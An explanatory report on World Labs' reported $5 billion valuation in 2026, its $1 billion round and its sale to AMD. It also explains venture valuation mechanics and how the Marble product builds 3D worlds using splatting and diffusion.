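# World Labs' reported $5 billion valuation, its 2026 funding round and its sale to AMD

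## The January 2026 report and the company behind it

World Labs is a San Francisco company that builds world models, which are AI models that represent an environment and can generate it or predict how it changes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded it with three colleagues in early 2024, and the chipmaker AMD bought it in November 2026. On 22 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of about $5 billion. That valuation was the price per new share under discussion multiplied by the company's total number of shares, although investors would be buying only a small part of the company.

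The fullest retelling of Bloomberg's report, SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs reportedly raising funding at $5B valuation* (2026), says the company could raise up to $500 million. Bloomberg's sources, whom SiliconANGLE does not identify, said the terms could still change. They did not say how World Labs would spend the money, and Bloomberg did not name the investors. eWEEK's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs in Talks for Fundraising at $5B Valuation* (2026) also treats the deal as unsettled, using the words "if agreed", and compares the $5 billion with an earlier valuation of around $1 billion. Neither outlet says whether the $5 billion is pre-money or post-money (before or after adding the new investment), which could make a difference of $500 million.

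Outlets that passed the story on added other details. SiliconANGLE thought it likely that at least a few of Nvidia, AMD, Adobe and Databricks would invest again, on the grounds that funding rounds almost always include earlier backers. It presented this as its own inference, but Digital Today, a Korean outlet, repeated it as part of what SiliconANGLE had reported. *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs eyes $5B valuation in new funding* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, stated without a source that Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz "are expected to participate". It also changed "up to" $500 million to "approximately" $500 million. SiliconANGLE also suggested that early users of World Labs' new programming interface might explain the higher valuation. That seems doubtful as a main cause, since the interface had opened to the public only the day before the report.

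The undated list of investors in World Labs' *About Us* includes both Nvidia and Temasek, the Singaporean state investment company. Nvidia joined in 2024. *Foley Represents NEA as Co-Lead Investor in Funding for AI Startup*, a notice from NEA's law firm, Foley & Lardner, includes Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, in that year's funding. It is less clear when Temasek invested. It is missing from Verdict's long list of 2024 backers and from the six investors World Labs (2026) named when it announced $1 billion of new funding on 18 February. That announcement ended its list with "among others", so Temasek may have invested then, but this is a guess. If Bloomberg named no investors in its report on the talks, then it did not report that Nvidia or Temasek was part of them.

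### The founders and the 2024 funding

Li is known for ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. One of those programs, AlexNet, helped set off the current interest in neural networks. According to Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li*, she had also been a vice president at Google, and she took temporary leave from a Stanford professorship to run World Labs while still overseeing the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

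The other three founders came from computer vision and graphics. Casado and Wang (2024), in *What’s In a World?*, describe their work in explaining why Andreessen Horowitz invested:

- Justin Johnson took a doctorate in Li's laboratory, became a professor at the University of Michigan, and did some of the original work on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the manner of another.
- Ben Mildenhall created neural radiance fields, or NeRF, a method that trains a neural network on photographs of a scene so that it can show the scene from new angles.
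- Christoph Lassner wrote Pulsar, a program that draws 3D scenes out of small spheres. It came before Gaussian splatting, the now common technique of building a scene from millions of soft-edged, semitransparent blobs.

Lassner has probably left World Labs. Machine Heart's *World Labs Unveils Three 3D Generation Papers While Co‑Founder Announces Departure* reports that he announced he was leaving because of an injury. BestHub, which republished the article, dates it to 13 June 2026 in its index *Tagged articles*. The sale announcement by World Labs (2026) is consistent with his departure, since it lists roles at AMD for Li, Johnson and Mildenhall but does not mention Lassner. His personal page still lists him as a co-founder and does not mention leaving, but this is weak evidence because such pages often go without updates. A single news report is also thin support for his departure.

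Accounts of the founding date differ by a few months. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, gives January 2024, and Rubloff writes in *World Labs Announced* that the company existed by early January at the latest. The Financial Times put the launch in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024). Casado and Wang recall Li approaching them about the idea in 2023.

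World Labs worked in secret until 13 September 2024, when it announced $230 million of funding. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Radical Ventures led the investment. The venture arms of Adobe, AMD, Databricks and Nvidia also invested, as did individuals including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. At the time, the company had 20 employees and no product. It declined to give a valuation, and the figure of more than $1 billion comes from press reports, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. The rise from $1 billion to $5 billion behind the January headlines is therefore based on two unconfirmed figures.

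Some of the 2024 investors also knew Li well. She was a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had known her for nearly two decades, during which she had often advised the firm. These ties could have made the investors generous about the price, or could equally have given them better information than a stranger would have about a company with nothing yet to sell.

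### World models, and why Li thinks language is not enough

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from text to predict which words come next. A world model learns from data such as video to predict scenes, including what a room looks like from the far corner or where a ball will go when it bounces. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the ball example and reports that many people in the industry expect this ability to matter for humanoid robots. World Labs' first product, Marble, generates 3D environments from text, images or video.

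The two kinds of model have more technology in common than the contrast suggests. The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI'* reported in 2024 that World Labs planned to build on the Transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT uses. Leading chatbots now take in pictures as well as text. The two kinds of model differ mostly in the data they learn from and what they have to predict.

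Li calls the missing ability spatial intelligence, which means perceiving, generating, reasoning about and acting in three-dimensional space. In a talk in April 2024, she showed a picture of a cat pushing a glass towards the edge of a table. A person who sees it immediately judges where the glass is, what will happen next and how to stop it, and can reach out without putting any of this into words. Li concluded that seeing and doing belong together, and in September 2024 she told Bloomberg that she wanted AI that could act as well as see and talk. At the time of the sale to AMD, she gave the same reason for having started the company, saying that the universe consists of things and that words alone are not enough to build a model of it.

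Casado and Wang make a related argument from human development. Children understand their surroundings by looking and handling before they can speak, and adults still use spatial reasoning in work as different as planning cities and discovering the structure of DNA. Casado and Wang wrote this to announce an investment, so it is advocacy. People start with spatial understanding, but it doesn't follow that machines must, and a current chatbot given Li's picture can say that the glass is about to fall.

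The case looks stronger for action. To catch the glass, a robot arm needs its distance in centimetres, which a correct sentence about the danger does not supply. In *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) presents measurement as the main point of World Labs' later work. It says users can get the diameter of a cup or the distance from a table to a wall from the model's output, then pass the numbers to a game engine or to the code that controls an arm.

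According to the same article, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Language models could learn from the text of the web, but hardly anyone has systematically recorded where objects stand or how much friction a surface has. Casado and Wang also count data among the key problems in building 3D world models, and call Li one of the world's foremost experts on it.

People use the term "world model" loosely, which makes companies hard to compare. Tech Times' *Feifei Li's World Labs Splits World Model Into Three Types* (2026) covers an essay in which World Labs sorts world models into three categories: renderers, which only produce images; simulators, which keep a full and measurable record of the space; and planners, which choose actions. World Labs has a stake in these categories, because it presents its own models as simulators and argues that simulators are the way to spatial intelligence.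 Still, the categories are useful, because a video that looks right from one camera position may contain nothing that a robot could measure.

### What "in talks" means

Private companies do not have to publish their share price, and World Labs did not disclose its 2024 or 2026 valuation. Reporters therefore depend on people close to a negotiation, who usually speak anonymously. The Information, for example, attributed news of another startup's fundraising to "a person with knowledge of the talks". Such a person might be a founder, an employee, an existing shareholder, an adviser, or an investor who is considering the deal or has turned it down. The closest evidence of who spoke to reporters about World Labs is from July 2024, when one of the Financial Times's sources on the company was an unnamed venture capitalist.

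Many of these people gain from a high number. Founders still negotiating can use a published price to hurry hesitant investors and discourage low offers, and existing shareholders can cite it as evidence that their stake has grown. An investor who hopes to buy wants a low price and has little reason to advertise the deal to rivals. None of this shows that anyone inflated the $5 billion figure, but it probably reached Bloomberg from someone with an interest in it, and readers could not tell who that was.

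Little is binding at this stage. Investors normally set out the price and their main rights in a term sheet, a short document that either side can usually still abandon. Often its only binding parts are promises to keep the terms secret and to negotiate with no one else for some weeks. Lawyers then examine the company's accounts and contracts, both sides sign a share purchase agreement, and the investors pay. "In talks" can describe any point before the signing, even before the term sheet. Reports that a company is in talks are common. In October 2026, for example, Bloomberg reported that Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, as retold in Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

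Both times details of World Labs' fundraising leaked, the company later announced at least double the leaked amount. In July 2024 the Financial Times's sources said it had raised about $100 million over two rounds; in September the company announced $230 million. In January 2026 Bloomberg's sources spoke of up to $500 million, and four weeks later the company announced $1 billion. The sources may have known only some of the details, or more investors may have joined afterwards. People who treated the January terms as settled were wrong about the sum and had no way to check the valuation.

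Some outlets still treated the $5 billion valuation reported in January as settled. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Firm World Labs Raises $1 Billion at $5 Billion Valuation* stated it as fact alongside the $1 billion raised in February. Reuters' *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs Raises $1 Billion for Spatial Intelligence Development* (2026) was more careful, noting that World Labs had disclosed no valuation and mentioning the January report separately.

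### Timeline, January to November 2026

The dates of the company's own announcements up to September come from World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

- **January:** Li appears on stage at the CES technology fair with Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, as AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) recalls.
- **21 January:** World Labs opens a programming interface that lets other companies build Marble into their software.
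- **22 January:** Bloomberg reports funding talks at a valuation of about $5 billion.
- **18 February:** World Labs announces $1 billion of new funding and gives no valuation.
- **19 March:** AMD announces that its venture arm took part in the February round.
- **3 June:** World Labs publishes its essay on the three types of world model.
- **13 June:** Machine Heart reports Lassner's departure.
- **21 July:** World Labs announces that it has bought SceniX, a robotics company.
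- **1 September:** World Labs introduces Atlas, its next world model.
- **28 September:** AMD agrees to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares.
- **November:** AMD completes the purchase, and Salesforce Ventures, one of the investors, lists World Labs as acquired.
- **12 November:** World Labs releases Atlas; the jobs link on its home page now leads to AMD.

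## What a $5 billion valuation means and how it is calculated

In a priced round, a startup and its new investors agree on a price per share, and the startup sells new shares at that price. The valuation is this price multiplied by the "fully diluted" number of shares, which counts every share that could exist as if it already did. That number includes shares that employees can buy under stock options, and even options set aside for people the company has not yet hired.

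Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* uses the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. It then had 388 million shares on a fully diluted basis, so its valuation was $15.46 × 388 million, or about $6 billion. About 19 million of those shares were unissued options, which added $300 million to the valuation.

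Dividing the amount invested by the share of the company it buys also gives a valuation. *Billion Dollar Tech Babies* (Damodaran, 2015) uses the example of an investor who pays $100 million for 10% of a company, which implies a value of $1 billion. Damodaran sees two problems with this estimate. The new money changes what the company is worth, and the investor's shares usually come with benefits that other shares lack.

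### Before or after the new money

The pre-money and post-money valuations differ by the amount of new cash, and the post-money figure determines the stake that the cash buys:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

At a valuation of $5 billion, the $500 million under discussion in January and the $1 billion announced in February would buy the following shares of World Labs:

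| New money | If $5 billion is pre-money | If $5 billion is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 9.1% (0.5 ÷ 5.5) | 10% (0.5 ÷ 5) |
| $1 billion | 16.7% (1 ÷ 6) | 20% (1 ÷ 5) |

Coverage of the January report does not make clear whether the $5 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. By contrast, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation that March of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised", which is a post-money figure.

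The $1 billion row also assumes that the investors in February paid the price under discussion in January. Singh (2026), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*, reports that the design software company Autodesk invested $200 million. If the January price held, Autodesk bought between 3.3% and 4% of World Labs. For the investors as a group, the difference between 16.7% and 20% is worth about $270 million at the $8.2 billion that AMD later agreed to pay.

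Whether the $5 billion is pre-money or post-money also affects the comparison with 2024. New cash raises a company's valuation without making existing shares more valuable, so the new pre-money valuation should be compared with the old post-money one. If World Labs was worth $1 billion after its 2024 funding and $5 billion after raising another $1 billion, its share price rose about fourfold. If the $5 billion was pre-money, the price rose fivefold. Either rise is steep compared with the median for AI companies in 2025, which the *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, written by Stanford, Zheng and Hu (2026) for the data company PitchBook, puts at 2.2 times in a Series B round and 1.9 times in the next round, Series C.

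### Why the whole company might not fetch $5 billion

Multiplying the share price by the number of shares works well for a listed company with one class of shares. Startups usually create a new class each time they raise money, and the average company that Gornall and Strebulaev studied had eight. The headline valuation applies the newest class's price to all of them.

Founders and employees normally hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares. The main extra right is the liquidation preference. When someone buys the company, each preferred investor can convert into common shares and take a percentage of the price, or can stay preferred and collect a fixed sum first. That sum is most often the amount the investor originally paid. So long as the sale brings in enough to cover it, the investor receives:

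payout = the larger of (share of the company × sale price) and (amount invested)

World Labs' own numbers can show the effect, with some assumptions about the terms. In this example, the February investors paid $1 billion for 20% of the company. The 2024 investors had paid $230 million for 23%, which the February sale reduced to 18.4%. Founders and employees own the other 61.6%. Both groups of investors have the ordinary right to their money back.

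| Sale price | February investors | 2024 investors | Founders and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $230 million | $270 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $460 million | $1.54 billion |
| $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.7 billion |

At a sale price of $1.5 billion, the February investors' 20% would bring them only $300 million, so they take back their $1 billion instead, leaving $500 million. The 2024 investors take back their $230 million, because converting their shares would bring them only $115 million. Founders and employees receive the remaining $270 million. Their shares were valued at $3.08 billion under the $5 billion headline valuation, so they have lost 91%, although the sale price is only 70% below that valuation.

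The February investors gain by converting to common shares only if the company sells for more than $5 billion. In a sale below that, their liquidation preference makes their shares worth more than common shares, and part of the price they paid was for this protection. Applying that price to shares without the protection overstates what the company is worth. The protection adds nothing in a sale above $5 billion, so if the February round had ordinary terms and a price near the January figure, liquidation preferences did not affect how the shareholders split AMD's $8.2 billion.

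Some investors get much stronger rights. Square promised its 2014 investors at least $18.56 worth of stock for each $15.46 share if the company went public. It went public a year later at $9 a share and had to give them another $93 million in shares. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back in a sale, ahead of all other shareholders. Its valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its true value fell by 67%. The case shows how a struggling company can report a rising valuation, though they do not accuse SpaceX of offering these terms for that purpose.

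### How much startup valuations overstate

Gornall and Strebulaev measured the gap for 135 American unicorns, meaning private companies with valuations above $1 billion, that had raised money by early 2017. With a team of lawyers and law students, they read each company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out the rights of each class of share. From it they derived a payout rule, f, which gives the newest investors' payment for every price at which the company might be sold or go public. They then assumed that these investors had paid a fair price for their own shares:

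I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X(T))]

I is the amount invested, T is the time until the sale or public offering, X(T) is the company's value then, and r is the interest rate on a safe investment. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted as in standard option pricing. The model assumes that the company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, and that the sale or offering comes after four years on average. Gornall and Strebulaev searched for the present value of the company, X(0), that makes the two sides equal, which let them price every other class of share.

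All 135 companies had post-money valuations above their estimated values. The gap averaged 48%, with a median of 37% and a range from 5% to 187%. On these estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Uber's valuation was only 12% above its estimated value because its newest investors had few special rights.

In one of the study's hypothetical examples, a company sells 10% of itself on ordinary terms at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Under the model, the company is worth $771 million, so the valuation is 30% too high. The January talks had the same proportions if the $5 billion was post-money, and the same overstatement would make World Labs worth about $3.9 billion. The overstatement is smaller in a larger round because well-protected shares make up more of the company. In the study's example, it drops to 14% if the new investors put in $400 million at the same valuation.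 For a $1 billion round at World Labs, it would be between 14% and 30%. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume ordinary terms and the model's inputs come from companies of a decade or more ago.

The finding holds up fairly well under different assumptions. Gornall and Strebulaev changed them one at a time and got medians between 23% and 48%. They also looked at 51 companies from the sample that had since gone public, been acquired or failed. The fifth with the worst outcomes had been overvalued by 113% on average, and the fifth with the best by 43%. This suggests that the estimates capture something real, but it does not confirm the exact size of the gap, because companies in trouble are also the most likely to need generous terms.

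*A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) later applied a fuller model to 19,000 companies and 37,000 rounds. It accounts for the effect of future rounds on today's shares. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56% more than common shares on average. But future rounds took away much of the value of unusually strong rights, so the first study may have exaggerated its most extreme cases.

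Further evidence comes from mutual funds, which have to publish values for the startup shares they own. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) found that a startup's newest and most senior shares were worth 48% more than the older preferred shares the funds held. But the funds valued the old shares almost as highly as the new ones, at 43% above the model's estimate. The difference between old and new shares disappeared only under extreme assumptions, such as volatility above 300% a year or a wait of more than 15 years.

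*Private company valuations by mutual funds*, by Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, also reports that funds often value the same private company very differently and rarely update their valuations. The fund manager Fidelity invested in World Labs in February. If it put the shares in its mutual funds, those funds had to estimate the shares' value themselves.

All these studies rely on similar option-pricing models, so they share the same weaknesses. Sialm (2024) raises several in *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, conference slides responding to the mutual fund paper of the same name. Volatility of 90% may be too high for the startups that mutual funds invest in. Companies do not go public or find buyers at random times, although the model assumes they do. New investors may also have received a discount because their shares are hard to sell, in which case the company is worth more than the model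 estimates.

The volatility objection matters little. When Gornall and Strebulaev cut volatility from 90% to 50%, the median overstatement fell only from 37% to 35%. Allowing investors an extra 2% a year for holding shares they cannot easily sell brought it to 34%. A much bigger discount for this difficulty in selling would presumably lower it further, but the discount's true size is hard to know.

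Investors seem to accept the general point. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a survey in which 91% of venture capitalists said that unicorns were overvalued, though the respondents may have had reasons other than share terms. The study also quotes a memo by Scott Kupor of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms that led World Labs' 2024 funding. Kupor writes that some firms value their holdings at the last round's price, while Andreessen Horowitz takes share terms into account and so reports lower values. His account flatters his own firm and is not a reply to the study, but he does concede that the last round's price can be too high.

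Recent public offerings are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. Stanford and colleagues count 17 American unicorns that went public in 2025, 14 of them at a valuation below one they had received privately. Many startups last raised money in the boom of 2021, and prices have fallen far since then, so share terms probably explain only part of the gap.

### How investors price a company with little revenue

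The usual ways to value a business are to forecast its cash flows or to multiply its revenue by the price-to-revenue ratio of similar companies. The National Law Review notes that both are difficult for fast-growing private companies in new markets, which may lack the financial records and close peers these methods need. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists. According to Buteau's summary, 20% of them, and 31% of early-stage investors, make no cash-flow forecast when they invest. Fewer than 30% of companies meet their projections.

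Early-stage investors more often begin with the amount they will invest and the stake they want, and let the price follow:

post-money valuation = new money ÷ share wanted

An investor who wants 10% of a company for $500 million values it at $5 billion, as does one who wants 20% for $1 billion. These stakes are not unusual. In 2025 the median stake that investors bought in an AI company was 17.5% in a Series B round, 14.1% in a Series C and 9.0% in later rounds, according to Stanford and colleagues, who say that competition among investors is pushing stakes down. So the $5 billion could have come from a normal stake and a very large investment, without any forecast of World Labs' revenue. This is a guess about World Labs, but the survey and the PitchBook data show that the method and the stakes are common.

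The cost of training large models could explain the size of the round, though there is little evidence for this because Bloomberg's sources did not say what the money was for. Founders who need $1 billion but will not sell more than 20% of their company must find investors willing to accept a valuation of at least $5 billion. SiliconANGLE found a job posting which indicated that World Labs was developing new world models as diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and wanted smaller versions that need less hardware. The posting confirms that the company had models to train, but not how much the training would cost.

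Investors also look at what others have recently paid. Physical Intelligence was a good comparison because it was another young company founded by AI academics. Its last round before March 2026 raised $600 million at a valuation of $5.6 billion, close to the sums in the World Labs talks. Going by Bloomberg's dates, that round took place in late 2025, shortly before those talks. The wider market also favoured AI companies. In Series C rounds in 2025, the median pre-money valuation was $463 million for AI companies and $296 million for others. In later rounds, it was $1.34 billion for AI companies and $405 million for others.

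This is good evidence that investors were paying extra for AI companies in general. It explains less about World Labs' reported valuation, which was nearly four times the late-round median for AI companies. Relying on comparable deals can also spread a mistake from one company to the next, if each investor relies on the price the last one paid.

Part of the price was probably for the founders, as few people have their experience in 3D computer vision. When Gompers and colleagues asked venture capitalists how they choose companies, they rated the management team as somewhat more important than the product or technology, but this doesn't show how much they will pay for a team. The 2024 funding offers a better hint. World Labs then had 20 employees, no product and a reported valuation of more than $1 billion, or over $50 million per employee, so investors were paying mostly for what these people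 might build. The argument is weaker for the $5 billion valuation because Marble was on sale by January 2026.

Finally, investors have to guess what their shares might sell for one day. According to Buteau, venture capitalists most often measure returns as multiples of the money invested and annual rates of return, and both depend on that price. An investor who buys at a $5 billion post-money valuation and wants to triple the money on average needs the company's expected future value to be $15 billion, ignoring any shares it issues later. A 30% chance of $50 billion and a 70% chance of nothing would be enough. If the chance of success were 20%, the same investor should accept a valuation of no more than about $3.3 billion. Nobody can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance at a two-year-old company, so reasonable investors could differ by well over a billion dollars on its valuation.

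Past results give only a rough idea of the odds. Agarwal and colleagues followed late-stage investments for five years and found that about 40% of the companies were still private at the end. Only Series C investments by venture capital firms were counted in a second figure, which showed that 14% had led to a public offering. A sale to a larger company is therefore an important part of what investors hope for, and technology companies sometimes pay a great deal, as when Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for $22 billion in 2014. World Labs already had several large technology companies among its shareholders, including AMD. Investors in January could have seen them as possible buyers, but it is unknown whether any investor estimated the chance of such a sale.

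## How Marble turns a picture or a sentence into a 3D world

Marble was World Labs' only product on sale when Bloomberg reported the funding talks. It turns text, images, video or rough 3D layouts into 3D worlds that people can explore in a web browser. The company previewed it in September 2025 and opened it to everyone on 12 November. The launch post, World Labs' *Marble* (2025), includes a hobbit kitchen with woven baskets and copper kettles that the model made from one sentence. Because anyone could try Marble, it was the best public evidence in January of what the company's technology could do.

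### How a computer stores a scene

A photograph shows a scene from one position, not what would come into view if the camera moved half a metre to the left. To draw the scene from any position, a computer needs a 3D description of it. Video games mostly use a mesh, a surface of flat triangles with pictures pasted onto them. Meshes suit walls and tables better than leaves, hair or smoke, and building a good one takes skill and time.

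The neural radiance field, or NeRF, which Ben Mildenhall and colleagues published in 2020, instead stores a scene as a function that a small neural network computes:

(position, viewing direction) → (colour, density)

Density measures how strongly the material at a point blocks light. It is near zero in air and high at the surface of a wall. Colour depends partly on the viewing direction, so the highlight on a polished table can shift as the viewer moves. To draw one pixel, the program follows an imaginary ray from the camera into the scene, computes colour and density at many points along it, and blends the results. During training, the program draws the scene from the camera position of each real photograph, compares the drawing with the photograph, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A network that matches dozens of photographs at once usually has the objects in about the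 right places.

NeRF was slow. The original version ran its network 256 times for every ray, so an 800-by-800-pixel picture needed about 164 million runs and took around 30 seconds on a powerful graphics chip. Someone walking through a scene needs at least 30 pictures every second.

Gaussian splatting, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the network with a long list of blobs, called splats. The list records each splat's position, width along three axes, rotation, opacity and colour. A splat is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards along the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Training still means drawing, comparing and adjusting, but the program now adjusts the numbers in the list. It also adds splats where detail is missing and deletes those that have become almost transparent.

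To show a view, the computer flattens each splat into an ellipse on the screen, sorts the splats from nearest to farthest, and calculates the colour C of each pixel:

C = Σ cᵢ aᵢ × Π (1 − aⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of splat i, and aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, which decreases towards the splat's edge. The product over every splat j in front of splat i is the fraction of splat i's light that gets past them.

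Suppose three splats overlap at a pixel, with opacities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 from front to back. The front splat has a weight of 0.5. Half the light from behind gets past it, so the middle splat has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Only a quarter gets past both, so the back splat has a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The background supplies the remaining 0.05 of the colour. If the splat with opacity 0.8 moved to the front, the weights would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. The background's share would stay the same but the pixel's colour would change, so the computer has to sort the splats first.

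NeRF converts density into opacity, then blends the points along a ray with the same formula. Splats are faster to draw because the computer doesn't have to run a network or search empty space. World Labs' free drawing program, Spark, displays splats on laptops, phones and virtual reality headsets, according to World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025).

### How a diffusion model fills the gaps

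NeRF and Gaussian splatting reconstruct what a camera saw, and they need many pictures to do it well. Mohapatra (2026), in *From Video to Digital Twin*, measured how much the number matters, using a television news tour of a Texas food bank. Mohapatra trained ordinary splats on some frames of the video, then drew the scene from the positions of frames held back for the test. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better:

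PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(largest possible pixel value² ÷ average squared error)

Mohapatra's runs scored lower with fewer training frames, and Marble often starts from one picture or none. In an aisle of pallet racks, the score was 21.2 decibels with 64 frames and 17.3 with 8, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 9% and 14% of the full brightness range. In the food bank's market area, going from 43 frames to 8 lowered the score by 5.4 decibels. The 8-frame runs were helped by camera positions that Mohapatra had worked out from all the frames.

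A diffusion model can supply what is missing. During training, a program mixes real pictures with random noise:

noisy picture = √s × original + √(1 − s) × noise

The number s runs from almost 1, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0, where it is nearly all noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this for perhaps a few dozen steps. The network can also take a sentence or part of a picture as input at each step, which steers the result towards something that fits that input.

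Diffusion works better than training a network to make a single best guess. The wall behind the camera in a photograph of a kitchen might have a window, a door or a row of shelves. A network trained to minimise its average pixel error tends to produce a blurred mixture of all three. A diffusion model produces one of them, and different starting noise can produce a different one. The wall looks sharp but is invented, so nobody should use it to measure the real kitchen. In its launch post, World Labs promises only that a world made from photographs of a real place will contain "elements of" that place.

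The generated views also have to agree. Suppose a model generates two views of a room separately, and a chair stands against the wall in one and ten centimetres away from it in the other. Each picture may look right on its own, but no arrangement of splats can match both. The fitting program then produces a blurred chair, or stray splats in mid-air that look right from only one camera position.

The problem grows with the size of the scene. In an experiment reported in *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026), researchers used an existing model, SEVA, to generate up to 32 videos of a scene, then reconstructed the scene in 3D. The videos became less consistent with each other as more were added. With earlier reconstruction methods, "extensive floating artifacts" appeared when the camera moved far from the generated views. The researchers' own method, designed to tolerate these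 inconsistencies, kept its scenes consistent. The experiment did not involve Marble, but any system that builds large scenes from generated views faces the same difficulty.

### What World Labs has published about the design

World Labs avoids some of this disagreement by first generating one wide picture, so the view to the left can't conflict with the view to the right. According to its guide for programmers, *World generation examples*, a text prompt first becomes a 360-degree panorama, which Marble then turns into a world. An ordinary photograph goes through the same two steps, and a user who already has a panorama can skip the first.

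The panorama is laid out like a map of the globe, 2,560 pixels wide and 1,280 high, according to World Labs. Each pixel covers about a centimetre of a wall four metres away, so Marble has to generate any finer detail a visitor would see by walking up to that wall. Because the panorama shows only what is visible from one point, Marble also has to estimate how far away everything is and generate hidden surfaces, such as the back of a sofa.

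How Marble does this is not public. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble* (2025) reported that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture, and took users' ability to export splats as the main clue. *WorldGen*, a paper about a competing system from Meta, groups Marble with systems that generate views and then build a scene from them, but calls this "a reasonable guess". The job posting that SiliconANGLE found mentions diffusion models, though it concerns models that World Labs was still developing in January. Marble therefore probably uses diffusion for both the panorama and the hidden parts of the scene, but this is unconfirmed.

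Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has been more open about a similar product. *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes a system that makes a panorama, plans camera paths through the scene, generates the views along them, aligns the results and fits splats to them. The process takes ten minutes, while World Labs estimates about 30 seconds for Marble's panorama and five minutes for the finished world. The paper was published in April 2026, five months after Marble's launch, which suggests that the general method was not much of a secret, although Tencent's design doesn't show how Marble works inside. If investors expected World Labs to stay ahead, they were probably relying on its data, the quality of its results or its next models.

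### Controlling and editing a world

A sentence leaves nearly every detail to the model, so many of Marble's features let users give it more direction. Users can supply several pictures and mark which one shows the front, back, left or right, and Marble fills the gaps between them. It also accepts short videos, which work best when the camera turns to show the whole space.

Most editing happens on the panorama. World Labs' *Create & edit* describes a workflow in which a user can change the panorama, generate a rough draft of the world in about 20 seconds, and go back to the panorama if something looks wrong. In one example from the launch post, the instruction is to turn the back wall of a room into a stage and replace the tables with low benches. World Labs' *Pano edit* says that users can outline the area they want to change, but that the model may slightly alter the surroundings. Editing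 a flat picture is quicker than editing millions of splats, and it probably lets World Labs use the same kind of technology as ordinary image editors. But Marble has to rebuild the world after each edit, and the parts that the panorama doesn't show may come out differently.

Chisel gives users control over the layout. They draw walls, add simple shapes such as boxes, or import existing 3D models. They then choose the panorama's camera position and describe the style they want, according to World Labs' *Chisel scene*. The same layout can become an art museum with a wooden floor or a Scandinavian bedroom with a view of glaciers.

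Chisel probably turns a layout into a panorama in which each pixel records a distance. A separate World Labs tool for programmers takes such a panorama and a written description and returns a colour panorama, and the company's sample program for that tool has "chisel" in its name. According to World Labs' *Depth to RGB*, the new textures "loosely adhere" to the shapes supplied. If Chisel works the same way, that would explain why it suits film sets and game levels better than engineering, where a doorway may need to be exactly 90 centimetres wide. A panorama of distances also records only the nearest surface in each direction, so a box behind a wall would be missing from it.

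Users can make a world bigger in two ways. With the expansion tool, they move to the edge of the world, where the picture becomes blurred or stops, and have Marble generate more. This takes about five minutes, and World Labs says the tool can add a room beyond a doorway but can't extend a world upwards or downwards. With the composer, users can create very large spaces by placing several finished worlds side by side, but they have to plan the layout and line up the joins themselves. World Labs used it to build a long train out of separate carriages.

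### Exporting splats, meshes and colliders

Users on paid plans can download Marble's worlds for programs such as Unreal Engine, Unity, Blender and Houdini, according to World Labs' *Exporting from Marble*. Without these downloads, Marble would be of limited use to a film studio or a robotics laboratory. The file types differ in size and purpose. The figures here come from World Labs' list of export formats and its *Mesh export*.

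| Export | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full splats | About 2 million splats | Best picture quality |
| Reduced splats | About 500,000 splats | Weaker devices |
| Collider mesh | 100,000–200,000 triangles, 3–4 MB | Collisions in games and simulations |
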